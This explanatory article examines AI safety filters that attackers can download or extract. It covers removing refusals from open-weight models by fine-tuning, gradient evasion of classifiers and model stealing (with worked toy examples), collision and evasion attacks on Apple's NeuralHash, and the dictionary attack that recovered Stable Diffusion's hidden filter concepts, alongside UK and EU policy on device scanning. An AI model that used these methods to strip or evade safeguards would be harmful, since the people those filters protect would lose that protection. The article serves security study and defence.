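# AI safety filters the attacker can inspect: safeguards in open-weight models and on devices

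## What it means for an attacker to hold the safeguard

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from producing or passing on harmful content. Many safeguards run on the servers of the company that offers the system, and users learn only whether a request went through. Others are distributed to users. Phone makers install moderation models on the phone itself, AI companies publish safety classifiers for anyone to download, and a developer who releases a whole model also releases its refusals and bundled filter. Attackers can then get a copy of the safeguard meant to stop them. How useful the copy is to them depends on whether they can switch the safeguard off or only study it. The phrase "open safeguard" covers both cases.

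### Weights, refusals and filters

A current AI model is a very long calculation that uses millions or billions of fixed numbers, called weights or parameters. Text or a picture goes in as a list of numbers, and the model multiplies and adds these with the weights to produce an answer. During training, a program sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the answers fit a large set of examples. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program to apply them has the model.

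An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, stresses that a company can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but nobody can undo the release.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. Developers use it for refusal training, among other things, in which the model sees many harmful requests, each paired with a polite refusal, until it learns to decline such requests. This behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and anyone who has those weights can train it away. Tse and colleagues also point to research in which training on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened a model's refusals.

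A filter is separate from the model and checks its inputs or outputs using rules (such as a list of banned words), a classifier, or both. A safety classifier is itself a model, trained to label text or images as allowed or disallowed under some policy. Usually it computes a score and blocks whatever scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful material but also more innocent material, so every owner of a filter accepts some mistakes of both kinds.

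### Three situations under one name

An attacker who downloads a model with its filter and runs both on their own computer controls the whole program and can leave the filter out. This is one form of removal, which means switching off, deleting or training away a safeguard on one's own copy. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), an ETH Zurich review of how openness affects the security of language models, states that output filtering "cannot be enforced for local deployments". The developer may publish a better filter but cannot make anyone use it. Refusals take a little more work to remove because they have no separate file to delete, but the same review cites several studies in which cheap fine-tuning removed them.

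When a filter is built into a phone, the operating system decides when it runs, and the phone's owner cannot simply delete it. But the filter's weights are stored on the phone, and a skilled person may be able to copy them and examine them on another computer. This doesn't change the filter on the phone, but the attacker can now try evasion, which means changing an input or output so that a working safeguard wrongly lets it pass.

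A company may run a chatbot on its own servers and put a published filter in front of it. An attacker can download the same filter, test inputs in private until one gets through, and send only that one to the service, so the operator sees a single unremarkable request. Whether this works depends on how closely the filter on the server matches the published one, since the operator may have fine-tuned it, changed its threshold or added another check behind it. Attacks often work despite such differences. The tendency of an attack prepared on one model to work on another is called transfer, and Zingg and colleagues cite cases of it even between unrelated models. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards agency (2025), covers transfer under its own heading in the part on evasion.

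| Situation | Can the attacker read the safeguard? | Remove it? | Rehearse against it? | Can the owner patch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and filter on the attacker's own computer | Yes | Yes | Yes, but has little need to | Only in new releases; old copies stay as they are |
| Filter inside a locked device | Yes, after extracting it | Not easily | Yes, on the extracted copy | Yes, through software updates |
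| Published filter in front of someone else's service | Yes | No | Yes, on a downloaded copy, if the attack transfers | Yes, on the operator's own servers |

On their own computer, attackers can remove the filter so easily that reading its weights hardly matters. The weights are useful to them in the two lower rows, where the filter keeps running and they have to get past it.

### What reading the weights adds

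*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against manipulated inputs, distinguishes two levels of access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most send inputs and observe the results. An example small enough to work by hand shows how large the difference is.

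A simple filter might use only two numbers from each input, x = (x₁, x₂). Its score is w·x + b, with weights w = (3, 4) and b = 0, so the score equals 3x₁ + 4x₂. The filter blocks every input that scores above 2, including (1, 1), which scores 7.

An attacker who can read w knows that the score falls fastest in the direction opposite to w. Since w has length 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²), each unit of movement in that direction lowers the score by 5. The input scores 7 and the threshold is 2, so the shortest change that reaches the threshold has length (7 − 2)/5 = 1. It moves the input from (1, 1) to (0.4, 0.2), which scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 and passes. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general formula for the shortest change as −f(x)·w/‖w‖², where f(x) is the score minus the threshold and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Here the change is −(5/25)·(3, 4), or (−0.6, −0.8).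 Other directions are less efficient. Lowering only x₂ takes a change of 1.25, lowering only x₁ takes 1.67, and moving along (4, −3) doesn't change the score.

A careful attacker would move an input past the threshold by some margin. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) observes that the owner can block an input that only just passes by shifting the threshold slightly. If the owner of the toy filter lowers the threshold to 1.9, the filter blocks (0.4, 0.2) again. But moving the input another 0.02 gets it through, and the attacker can make that move, or a much bigger one, in advance. The attacker is limited by the need for the changed input to still do its job. Biggio and colleagues tested their method on detectors of malicious PDF files. An attacker cannot simply remove content from such a file, so the researchers capped how far each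 file could move from the original.

If the weights are hidden and the attacker can only send queries, a service that returns the score reveals the weights and b in three queries. The input (0, 0) returns 0, which is b. Since b is 0, the weights are the scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 3 and 4. A few more queries locate the threshold. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used the same idea on commercial services. For a common type of classifier that takes d numbers as input and reports its confidence, d + 1 random queries are enough to solve for all the weights. They trained one model on Amazon's service as a stand-in for a victim's, then copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

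A service can answer only "allowed" or "blocked", which helps less than one might hope. Starting from (1, 1), the attacker lowers x₁ to find where the verdict flips, halving the search interval with each query. Eleven queries locate that point to within a thousandth, and eleven more do the same for x₂. The two crossings are 1.67 and 1.25 away, and the weights are inversely proportional to these distances, so their ratio is 3 to 4. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) proves that a similar procedure works against any linear filter with continuous inputs. It finds a change that gets past the filter and is as close to the smallest possible as the attacker likes, and the number of queries grows only moderately with the number of inputs. Tramèr and colleagues attacked more complicated models and needed up to 100 times as many queries without confidence values, but their copies still matched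 the targets on more than 99% of possible inputs.

So a query interface slows the attacker down but doesn't keep the secret for good. Its more durable advantage is that every query crosses the owner's server, where an operator can notice, limit or cut off the traffic. A picture 224 pixels on a side holds about 150,000 numbers, and eleven queries for each would come to more than 1.5 million. Zingg and colleagues count rate limits and monitoring among the tools that disappear once people run a model on their own hardware. An attacker can also avoid most of the queries by training an imitation of the filter on similar data and attacking that, which Biggio and colleagues treat as the standard case of limited knowledge. The attack must then also work on the real filter, whereas an attacker with a published filter can work on it directly.

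### The same thing with a neural network

Real safety classifiers are neural networks, and the direction that lowers their score fastest changes from input to input. The gradient therefore takes the place of w. For each number in the input, it records how much the score would rise if that number rose very slightly. Together, these entries point in the direction that raises the score fastest. For a linear filter, the gradient is w everywhere. For a network, a computer calculates it layer by layer from the weights, which is why the attacker wants them. The attacker changes the input by a small step against the gradient, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the score drops below the threshold.

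DeepFool does this with the toy formula. At each step it treats the network as linear near the current input, applies the shortest change that would work on that linear approximation, and repeats from the result. On GoogLeNet, a network for recognising objects in photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed changes that averaged about 0.2% of the size of the picture, and each took under a second to compute. On networks for handwritten digits, the changes had to be between 11% and 20%. None of these networks was a safety filter, so the figures do not carry over to safety filters. But they show that a network can be accurate on ordinary pictures and still misclassify inputs very close to almost all of them.

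Ordinary testing would miss many of those mistakes. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A test on a million random inputs would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. An attacker who follows a gradient searches for failures instead of sampling at random.

Gradient descent can also get stuck on a flat stretch where the filter still blocks the input. Text is harder to attack than images because a word cannot change by 0.2%. The gradient leads to points between words, so the attacker has to look for a real word nearby. Even so, Zingg and colleagues find in the literature that white-box attacks on language models are highly effective and can beat the best black-box attacks. They add that black-box attacks already succeed often, so in some cases white-box access helps less than one might expect.

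Some designers have tried to hide or flatten the gradient. According to *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), this makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them, because the attacker can find a manipulated input using another model with usable gradients, then use it against the defended model.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

Cryptographers have long planned for an enemy who has captured the equipment. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs' principle, is that the system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Its security depends entirely on the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". An army that loses a cipher machine changes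 the key and keeps using the same type of machine.

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers. A defender should assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence, except perhaps a small secret. The defender must be able to replace that secret easily if it leaks, and nobody should be able to work it out by sending queries.

It is hard to find any part of a safety classifier that could serve as a secret key, as in a cipher. Replacing the weights requires retraining, and queries can leak them anyway. The threshold is a single number that an attacker can find with a dozen or so queries. An attacker who lacks the training data can gather similar data elsewhere. The underlying difficulty is that a cipher can turn the same message into completely different output under each key, while a classifier should give the same verdict on the same harmful picture whatever the key.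 A key could therefore usefully change little besides the classifier's mistakes.

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a classifier with a secret key in one of its processing stages and a different key for each copy, for example for each self-driving car. The proposal assumes that the attacker sees the classifier's output but cannot observe the inside of the network. Someone who runs the classifier on a home computer can observe all of it, including the key. Such a key needs to be kept on a server or in locked hardware to stay secret. Carlini and colleagues accept randomness that the system draws afresh for every input, since there is no stored value to steal, but an attacker who runs the program can replace the random draw with a fixed value.

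### Why publish a safeguard anyway

Kerckhoffs told designers to assume that the enemy has the system. A developer can follow that rule without publishing anything, so arguments for publishing need some other basis.

Outsiders who hold a safeguard can check what it does. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, studied the filter of a popular image generator whose makers had left it undocumented and disguised the list of things it blocked. People who built applications on the generator could not judge what the filter missed, so they could not fill the gaps. A disguised list can also hide censorship. Rando and colleagues ask developers for open documentation, a public and regularly updated account of known failures, and a contact for people who find new ones. Tse and colleagues add that outside testers who hold the weights can attack a model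 with the same tools a real attacker would use, which gives a more realistic result than probing from outside.

A small forum or a school lacks the data and money to train a safety classifier, but it may well be able to run a published one. It can then keep its users' messages on its own machines and fine-tune the classifier for a language or local problem that the developer never considered. Without a published classifier, it may have to rely on a list of banned words, which a spammer can evade without using gradients.

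The argument that outsiders can repair flaws comes from open-source software, where many readers find bugs and a fix often changes only a few lines. It is weaker for language models, and Zingg and colleagues doubt that it carries over. Fine-tuning a flaw away is unreliable and sometimes only hides it better, and retraining from scratch is expensive. Incentives also differ, because a company installs a software patch to protect itself, whereas a person who uses a model to do harm has no reason to install a patch that would prevent it, and other people's patched copies don't protect the victims.

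That objection is strongest against a model on the attacker's own computer. A hosted service can replace its filter the day after a researcher reports a hole in it, and every user gets the new one whether they want it or not. A phone maker can do much the same with an update, though more slowly. Outside repair can work in these two situations if the researcher finds the hole before an attacker does. Zingg and colleagues are not optimistic that researchers will get there first. They write that finding a weakness now depends mostly on how much computing power someone is willing to use, and that an attacker who profits directly may well use more.

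## Scanning on the phone: Apple's NeuralHash and the British plan of 2026

In 2021 Apple announced a system that would check photographs on a customer's own device for known images of child sexual abuse before they are uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the first prominent system to move such detection from a company's servers to its users' devices. According to the paper, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than 21 million reports of online child sexual exploitation in 2020, 28% more than in 2019.

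Moving the check to the phone meant that the people Apple hoped to catch would each own a copy of it.

### From a picture to 96 bits

A hash is a short string of bits that a program computes from a file to identify it. With a cryptographic hash, changing one pixel changes the whole string, so a picture re-saved at lower quality no longer matches the original. A perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar or, ideally, identical hashes. Apple's version was NeuralHash. The phone would compute the hash of each photograph and compare it with a list of hashes that child-protection organisations had supplied from known abuse images. Any picture that wasn't a copy of one of those images should pass, whatever it showed.

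NeuralHash first shrinks the picture to 360 by 360 pixels, which is 388,800 numbers at three colour values per pixel. A neural network with 1.8 million parameters turns these into 128 numbers, called features, which describe the picture abstractly. To train such a network, a developer gives it a photograph, an altered copy (scaled or cropped, say) and an unrelated photograph. The training program adjusts the weights until the features of the first two are close together and those of the third are far from both.

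The picture's 128 features are the coordinates of a point in 128-dimensional space. Ninety-six planes cut through that space, and each contributes one bit, which is 1 if the point lies on one side and 0 if on the other. To find the side, the phone multiplies each feature by a number fixed for that feature and plane, adds the products and checks whether the total is positive.

An example with two features and three planes can be drawn on paper, with the planes as lines. Suppose the first bit is 1 when z₁ is positive, the second is 1 when z₂ is positive, and the third is 1 when z₁ − z₂ is positive.

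| Picture | z₁ | z₂ | z₁ − z₂ | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 2 | 111 |
| Copy saved at lower quality | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 111 |
| Unrelated picture | −2 | 1 | −3 | 010 |

The three lines divide the sheet into six wedges, and every point in a wedge gets the same hash. The copy has moved a little but stays in its wedge, so it still matches. A very different picture with features (30, 1) would also match. Two different pictures with the same hash are called a collision. Every hash has collisions because there are far more possible pictures than hashes.

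An attacker may want to avoid a match or to force one. To hide the original from a list containing 111, the attacker has to move it out of its wedge, across any of the wedge's borders. The nearest line is one unit away, and lowering z₂ from 1 to just below 0 crosses it and changes the hash to 101. To make the original match a list containing 010, the attacker has to move it into one particular wedge, and the shortest route there is three units long. In the real system, changing any one of the hash's 96 bits is enough to hide a picture if the list holds only exact hashes, while a forced match requires all 96 to be correct. Attackers can change only the pixels, and they can use the network's gradient to find which ones to change.

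### August 2021

Outsiders obtained the central part of Apple's system before Apple had switched the system on. On 18 August 2021, the security writer Bruce Schneier reported in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* that someone had found NeuralHash in iOS 14.3, a version of the iPhone's operating system already in use. Schneier (2021) wrote that early tests showed it tolerated resizing and compression but not some other common edits, and that a first collision, meaning two different images with the same hash, had already been found. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* identifies the finder as a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar, who had rebuilt the algorithm in Python and published the result that morning. Within hours, another developer, Cory Cornelius, had constructed a collision.

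Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the final one, and that it had made the algorithm public so that researchers could verify it. The second statement weakens the first, because the final version would also have been on customers' phones, where somebody could extract it in the same way. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University and a critic of the plan, told the news site Motherboard that if this function had collisions, he expected the final one to have them too. Struppek and colleagues later reached much the same view about any updated network, because their attacks need only a gradient.

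The researchers' copy of NeuralHash came from a Mac. To check its accuracy, they hashed 100,000 images with it and with a separately extracted version. Only one hash differed, by one bit.

### What the attacks achieved

To test forced matches, Struppek and colleagues hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs as a stand-in for a list of forbidden images. They then tried to alter each of 10,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, so that its hash equalled the closest one on the dog list. They succeeded with 90.81% of the photographs, after about 1,190 steps on average. The altered pictures had an average visual similarity of 0.96 to their originals, where 1 means identical. Most had patches of altered colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

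Aiming for the closest of 20,580 hashes was easier than aiming for one prescribed hash, so an attacker who knew only a few of the real entries might have done worse. But that attacker could choose photographs that happened to work and discard the rest.

Hiding a picture was far easier. When the researchers only had to change the hash, they succeeded on all 10,000 photographs, in about five steps each, and the similarity score stayed at 0.9999. In another version of the test, they changed as few pixels as possible, an average of 21.5 out of nearly 130,000, and failed on fewer than 2% of the photographs.

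The owner of a list could add the near neighbours of each hash, so that changing one bit is no longer enough to avoid a match. Struppek and colleagues therefore repeated the attack and kept going until at least half the bits had changed. It still worked every time, with a similarity of 0.96. Adding neighbours also makes the list grow quickly. A 96-bit hash has 96 neighbours that differ in one bit, 4,560 that differ in two and 142,880 that differ in three, and every extra entry is another hash that an innocent picture can match.

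They also tried edits that anyone can make in an ordinary image editor, without the weights or any calculation. On 1.28 million photographs, moderate compression changed about 2% of the hash bits, while some other simple edits changed around a third. So part of NeuralHash's weakness did not depend on attackers being able to inspect it. A copy of the network would still have let someone making such edits check in private whether they had worked.

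The last experiment tested how much a hash reveals about its picture. Struppek and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a picture's subject from its hash alone, out of 1,000 possibilities. Its first guess was right 4.34% of the time, against 0.1% for random guessing. With 85 broader categories, it was right 8.76% of the time, against about 1.2%. This reveals little about any one photograph. The researchers worry more about someone who holds all the hashes from a person's phone, since many weak guesses together might show what that person tends to photograph.

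### Hiding an image and framing a person

NeuralHash was the first of several checks. Apple kept the list of forbidden hashes secret by storing it on phones in encrypted form. An account had to pass a threshold of 30 matches before the company would look at anything. A second, unpublished hash on Apple's servers would then test the matching pictures again, and a human reviewer would look at any that still matched. Apple put the chance of flagging an account by accident at one in a trillion.

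That estimate covers accidental matches, not deliberate ones. At the success rate that Struppek and colleagues achieved, an attacker would need about 34 attempts to make 31 matching pictures, so the threshold alone would not have stopped an attacker from framing an innocent person.

Eric Rescorla nevertheless argued in *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on his security blog Educated Guesswork, that the collision changed little. He treats hiding and framing separately. To frame someone, an attacker must know at least one hash on the list. Encryption makes this harder, although anyone who has a known abuse image can hash it. The attacker must then get harmless-looking pictures onto the victim's phone and have the victim keep and upload them. The pictures are then checked with a second hash, which the attacker cannot test against beforehand, and finally by a reviewer, who can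 see that they show nothing illegal. The researcher Nicholas Weaver similarly told Motherboard that an attacker could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers with garbage.

Rescorla was less sure about the second hash. It helps only if pictures that collide under NeuralHash usually don't collide under it. A second hash computed from the output of the first, for instance, would look different and repeat every collision. Apple had not published figures that would settle this. He also thought human review would work badly if there were a great deal to review, which leaves an attacker the option of flooding it. (The section on published filters in front of a hosted model returns to false alarms as an attack.)

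Rescorla saw no clear countermeasure to evasion apart from keeping NeuralHash secret, which would have undercut Apple's promise that outsiders could verify the system. But he pointed out that Apple would scan only photographs being uploaded to iCloud, so anyone with something to hide could turn uploading off. An attacker who can avoid a filter by changing a setting gains very little from using gradients to evade it, and the design made sense only for detecting people who would make no effort to avoid it.

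This argument holds for the system Apple announced, but it depends on features that other systems may lack. Struppek and colleagues observe that a second check on the server works only if the provider can open the pictures. A messaging service with end-to-end encryption cannot open them, because only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. It would have to send flagged pictures out of the encrypted conversation or trust the phone's result, which the researchers could manipulate nine times in ten.

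Secret hashes also do not protect users against whoever controls the list. Struppek and colleagues describe how a government could add political images to it, or circulate protest photographs altered to match an existing entry and see whose phones report them. A conscientious reviewer would reject those matches, so the danger depends on whom the reviewers work for. Users cannot check the list for political images because they cannot read it.

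Apple never tested the whole chain. It quietly shelved the plan in 2022 after the criticism, as Martin (2026) recalls in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*.

### Filters for the phone's own user

Apple kept a different kind of on-device filter, Communication Safety, which checks pictures that a child receives or is about to send for nudity. Google's messaging app for Android has a similar feature, Sensitive Content Warnings, which blurs pictures that appear to contain nudity. Both use a classifier that analyzes what a picture appears to show, so they can flag new photographs that aren't on any list of known images.

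The two kinds of filter also differ in who learns the result. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a reader who observes that Communication Safety tries to keep children from receiving and sending nudity, while European plans to scan messages aim to catch adults who share abuse images. A warning on a child's screen doesn't lead to an accusation against anyone. If an attacker tricks the classifier into a false alarm, the child sees a blurred picture of something harmless, so the attacker has little to gain from a framing attack.

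In 2026 the British government decided that features of this kind should be compulsory. On 8 June the prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave Apple and Google three months to stop children from taking, sending or seeing nude pictures on their phones, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK’s Starmer gives Apple, Google 3 months* (2026). The demand covered both new phones and tablets and those already in use. Adults would have to prove their age to take or view such pictures. Companies that failed to act would face a new law with fines and, as a last resort, criminal liability for their executives.

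Culture secretary Lisa Nandy reported the outcome to Parliament on 8 September. *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* (2026) credits Apple and Google with significant commitments, including progress towards blocking nude images on children's devices instead of only blurring them. Apple had already connected age checks in its operating system to protections in its own iMessage and FaceTime services. Nandy judged that this fell short and promised a law "as soon as we can", without giving a date. *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that neither company's system yet blocked users from taking or sending nude images across the whole device.

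The planned law goes much further than a warning in one app. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) says the block must cover every feature of the device, including the camera and apps from other companies. It must be on by default, and only an adult who passes a robust age check may turn it off. If the companies build all this themselves, the government will reconsider whether it needs the law.

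Ofcom, the regulator that enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, finished new child-safety rules on 16 November and stated that the Act gives it no power to regulate devices. Martin reports that Ofcom was responding to campaigners who wanted phones to scan for abuse images before encryption. The new rules require large platforms to look for such images, including uncatalogued ones, but only in what users share publicly. For encrypted chats, platforms may judge a whole group by its profile picture, description or known coded terms.

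Under section 121 of the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can still order a company to use accredited software to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. The government's accuracy standards for accreditation came into force only in September, and Ofcom has not announced that any tool has met them.

### Who would attack a nudity filter?

With NeuralHash, the phone's owner was the suspect, but the British plan assumes that the owner is a child whom the filter protects, so the attacker may be someone else.

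An adult who grooms or blackmails children usually has no access to the child's phone, but can buy the same model of phone and, with enough skill, extract the classifier and practise attacks on it, as Struppek and colleagues did with NeuralHash. This could help with pictures the adult sends, since a sender can alter a file before sending it. It helps much less with pictures that the adult pressures the child into taking, because the filter would examine those in the camera, and no one can adjust a scene in front of a lens pixel by pixel. The extortion cases that the British government cites mostly involve pictures the child is pressured into taking, so white-box access matters less here than it did for hashing.

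The child may also want to get around the filter. A teenager who sends a picture willingly, or on a blackmailer's instructions, is more likely to borrow an older device or an adult's account than to compute gradients to fool the classifier. The weak point is then the age check, because the filter does nothing if the phone has its user recorded as an adult.

Adults who resent proving their age make up a third and much larger group. They mean no harm, but they have a reason to look for a way to switch the filter off, and children can use any method these adults share.

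This suggests that testing the classifier's accuracy would cover only part of the system. None of this is evidence of how the compulsory filters would perform, because nobody has built them yet.

### Child safety and privacy

The NSPCC, a British children's charity, says that online child sexual abuse often starts with a child sharing a single nude or semi-nude picture. Child-safety groups want safeguards on the phone partly because a filter in the camera could intervene before that picture exists, whereas a moderator can at best remove it later. The NSPCC's *MPs demand action from Big Tech* (2026) reports a letter in which 106 members of Parliament urged Apple and Google not to wait for the law. The signatories note that the crimes happen where moderators cannot see them and that Britain's planned social media ban for under-16s does not cover private messaging services. The charity estimates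 that police will have recorded 11,400 online child sexual abuse offences in the four months after the June ultimatum, about 100 a day.

The government cited figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks abuse images online, which received 19 reports of sexual extortion through its service for children in 2022 and 394 in 2025. Nandy also told Parliament that children themselves had produced 91% of "these images". Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), the official record of the debate, attaches a correction, dated the next day, to that passage. In the government's press release, 91% is instead the share of the charity's 2024 reports of online child sexual abuse that contained some self-generated material. These figures measure the harm, but not how much of it a filter would prevent. That will depend on how many children encounter the filter when it could make a difference and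 how many get past it.

Privacy experts are concerned that scanning on devices puts a scanner on every phone, including those of people nobody suspects. In a 2021 paper that Struppek and colleagues discuss, the computer scientist Hal Abelson and a group of well-known security researchers argue that a system built to find clearly illegal material will come under great pressure to look for other things, and that people would then have little chance to resist. They regard scanning on devices as bulk interception in practice, spread over everybody's phones. Security researchers also object that encryption loses its purpose if software reads a message before encrypting it. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against the EU's scanning plans at the start of December 2026, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Breyer himself campaigns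 against those plans.

The strength of these objections depends on the design. A nudity filter that tells only the child what it found intercepts nothing in the usual sense, and the charities can fairly say that no one else sees the picture. The worry about expansion remains, because the software updates that let phone makers patch a filter could also make it search for something new or report what it finds. Apart from scanning, Britain's plan would also reduce adults' privacy by requiring them to prove their age to use their own cameras without restriction. How intrusive that is depends on the method of proof, which the government has not specified.

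In the EU, the dispute is about scanning that does produce reports. The European Commission proposed a law in 2022 that would have extended detection to encrypted messages. No permanent law has followed, and temporary rules let providers choose to scan unencrypted messages. Google, Meta and Microsoft are among those that do. The current rules run until 3 April 2028 and expressly exclude end-to-end encrypted communications, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community.

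Talks on permanent rules have stalled over whom to scan and for what. At least nine member states want companies to be free to search everyone's unencrypted messages for known abuse images, new ones and attempts at grooming. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to specific users and known images, and to require prior approval, which would come from a judge according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). Child-protection organisations want the wider scope. The Internet Watch Foundation considers matching known images effective and compatible with privacy, and a coalition of children's rights groups has asked for a permanent legal basis that includes grooming.

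By the summer of 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out, which would also have kept scanners off the phone, but that agreement now looks less secure. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the talks for the member states, under which the rules on voluntary scanning would no longer explicitly protect encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warns that companies could then check messages on the device before encrypting them. The proposal would allow this but not require it. A company that did so would face the problem that Apple's server-side checks were meant to solve, but its service would be designed so that its servers cannot access the pictures. The negotiators are due to finish on 8 December 2026, and if they fail, the temporary rules stay in force until 2028.

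## The image filter bundled with Stable Diffusion

On 22 August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, for anyone to download. Its safety filter ran on the user's own computer, so Stability AI had none of the control over it that a phone maker has over its nudity filter. According to Rando and colleagues, the developers added the filter only three days before the public release, nine days after a limited release to researchers had begun.

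### Seventeen vectors

The filter checked only the finished picture, not the written request. It first ran the picture through CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to turn a picture and its caption into similar vectors (lists of 768 numbers here). A developer can also use CLIP to turn a word into a vector, then compare it with a picture's vector to measure how well the two match. The filter's developers stored 17 such word vectors, one for each banned word or phrase.

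The filter used cosine similarity to compare the picture's vector with each banned concept's vector. It multiplied the two vectors entry by entry, added the results and divided the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each concept had its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22, and the filter blacked out any picture whose similarity to at least one concept exceeded that concept's threshold.

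In an invented example, the vector (2, 1, 2) represents the picture and (3, 0, −2) represents the banned concept. The products of their matching numbers add up to 6 + 0 − 4 = 2. The vectors' lengths are 3 and about 3.61, so the similarity is 2/(3 × 3.61), or about 0.185. If the threshold is 0.19, the similarity is below it and the picture passes.

Three more vectors represented "special care" concepts, all of them descriptions of children. The filter didn't block a picture just for matching one of these, but a match lowered all 17 thresholds by 0.01. In the example, this lowers the threshold to 0.18, so the filter blocks the same picture.

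### Recovering the list

The developers published the filter's code but listed the blocked concepts as vectors, not words. Rando and colleagues recovered the words with a dictionary attack, a method hackers use to recover passwords from stolen databases. They collected the 10,000 most common English words, several lists of obscenities and body parts, and the names of large Reddit forums, ran them through the version of CLIP that the filter uses, and looked for vectors identical to the stored ones. The computation took about a minute on a graphics card that anyone can rent for less than a dollar.

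This search was easier than cracking a password, where a wrong guess gives no sign of how close it is. CLIP gives related words similar vectors, so when no single word matched exactly, the researchers could use the closest words to guess a phrase. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came close on the other two. They later learned that LAION, the organisation behind the model's training data, had the plain list in an online repository that nobody had linked to, and the list confirmed their results.

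All 17 concepts referred to nudity or sex, so the filter did not block violence or gore. This was true even when the victims were children, because the special-care vectors only tightened the thresholds for those 17 concepts.

### Mistakes in both directions

The filter also missed some of what it was meant to catch. CLIP produces one vector for the whole picture, so a busy scene dilutes the signal from any one part of it. Suppose that nudity contributes 1 unit in the direction of a banned concept and everything else in the picture contributes 4 units at right angles to it. The similarity is 1/√17, or 0.24, and the filter blocks the picture. In a busier scene, with 6 units of other things, the similarity falls to 1/√37, or 0.16, and the picture passes. CLIP does not combine the parts of a scene this simply, but about half of the explicit pictures from one request for a busy scene did get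 through. An attacker could use this method without the weights or the hidden list.

The filter sometimes blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked for pictures of Donald Trump in swimwear, and the filter blocked 8 of 15, although none was explicit. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. For some reason, CLIP placed pictures of Trump close to one of the banned terms. Fifteen pictures are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but Schramowski (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, also found that the filter raised too many false alarms, and so used other classifiers to count inappropriate pictures.

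These faults didn't matter to someone who ran Stable Diffusion at home and wanted explicit pictures, because the filter was a separate module that the user could leave out. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) observe in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that the public code and weights made it easy to disable. The faults affected people who kept the filter on, such as the builder of a drawing app for the general public, whose customers might see gore or find harmless pictures blacked out.

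### The dispute over hiding the words

The Stable Diffusion team told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the list of concepts to spare users the explicit terms in it. In the model's description on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, natolambert gave another reason, that the team wanted to make reverse-engineering less likely (*Add safety module functionality to readme*). Under natolambert's text, a user asked for at least a broad hint of what the filter detected besides nudity, but it detected only sexual content.

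A minute of rented computing was enough to refute the second reason. Rando and colleagues accept that the first has some merit but think the harm to application builders outweighs it. The first reason also doesn't require much secrecy. The developers could have put the 17 terms behind a warning and still stated that the filter covered only nudity and sex, so that the maker of a drawing app would know to add a check for violence.

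Knowing how the filter works also helps people repair it. Rando and colleagues propose checking each part of an image separately, retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight, or checking the text prompt as well as the image. These repairs would help app builders, but a safeguard against someone who can leave out the filter has to be part of the model.

### Moving the safeguard into the weights

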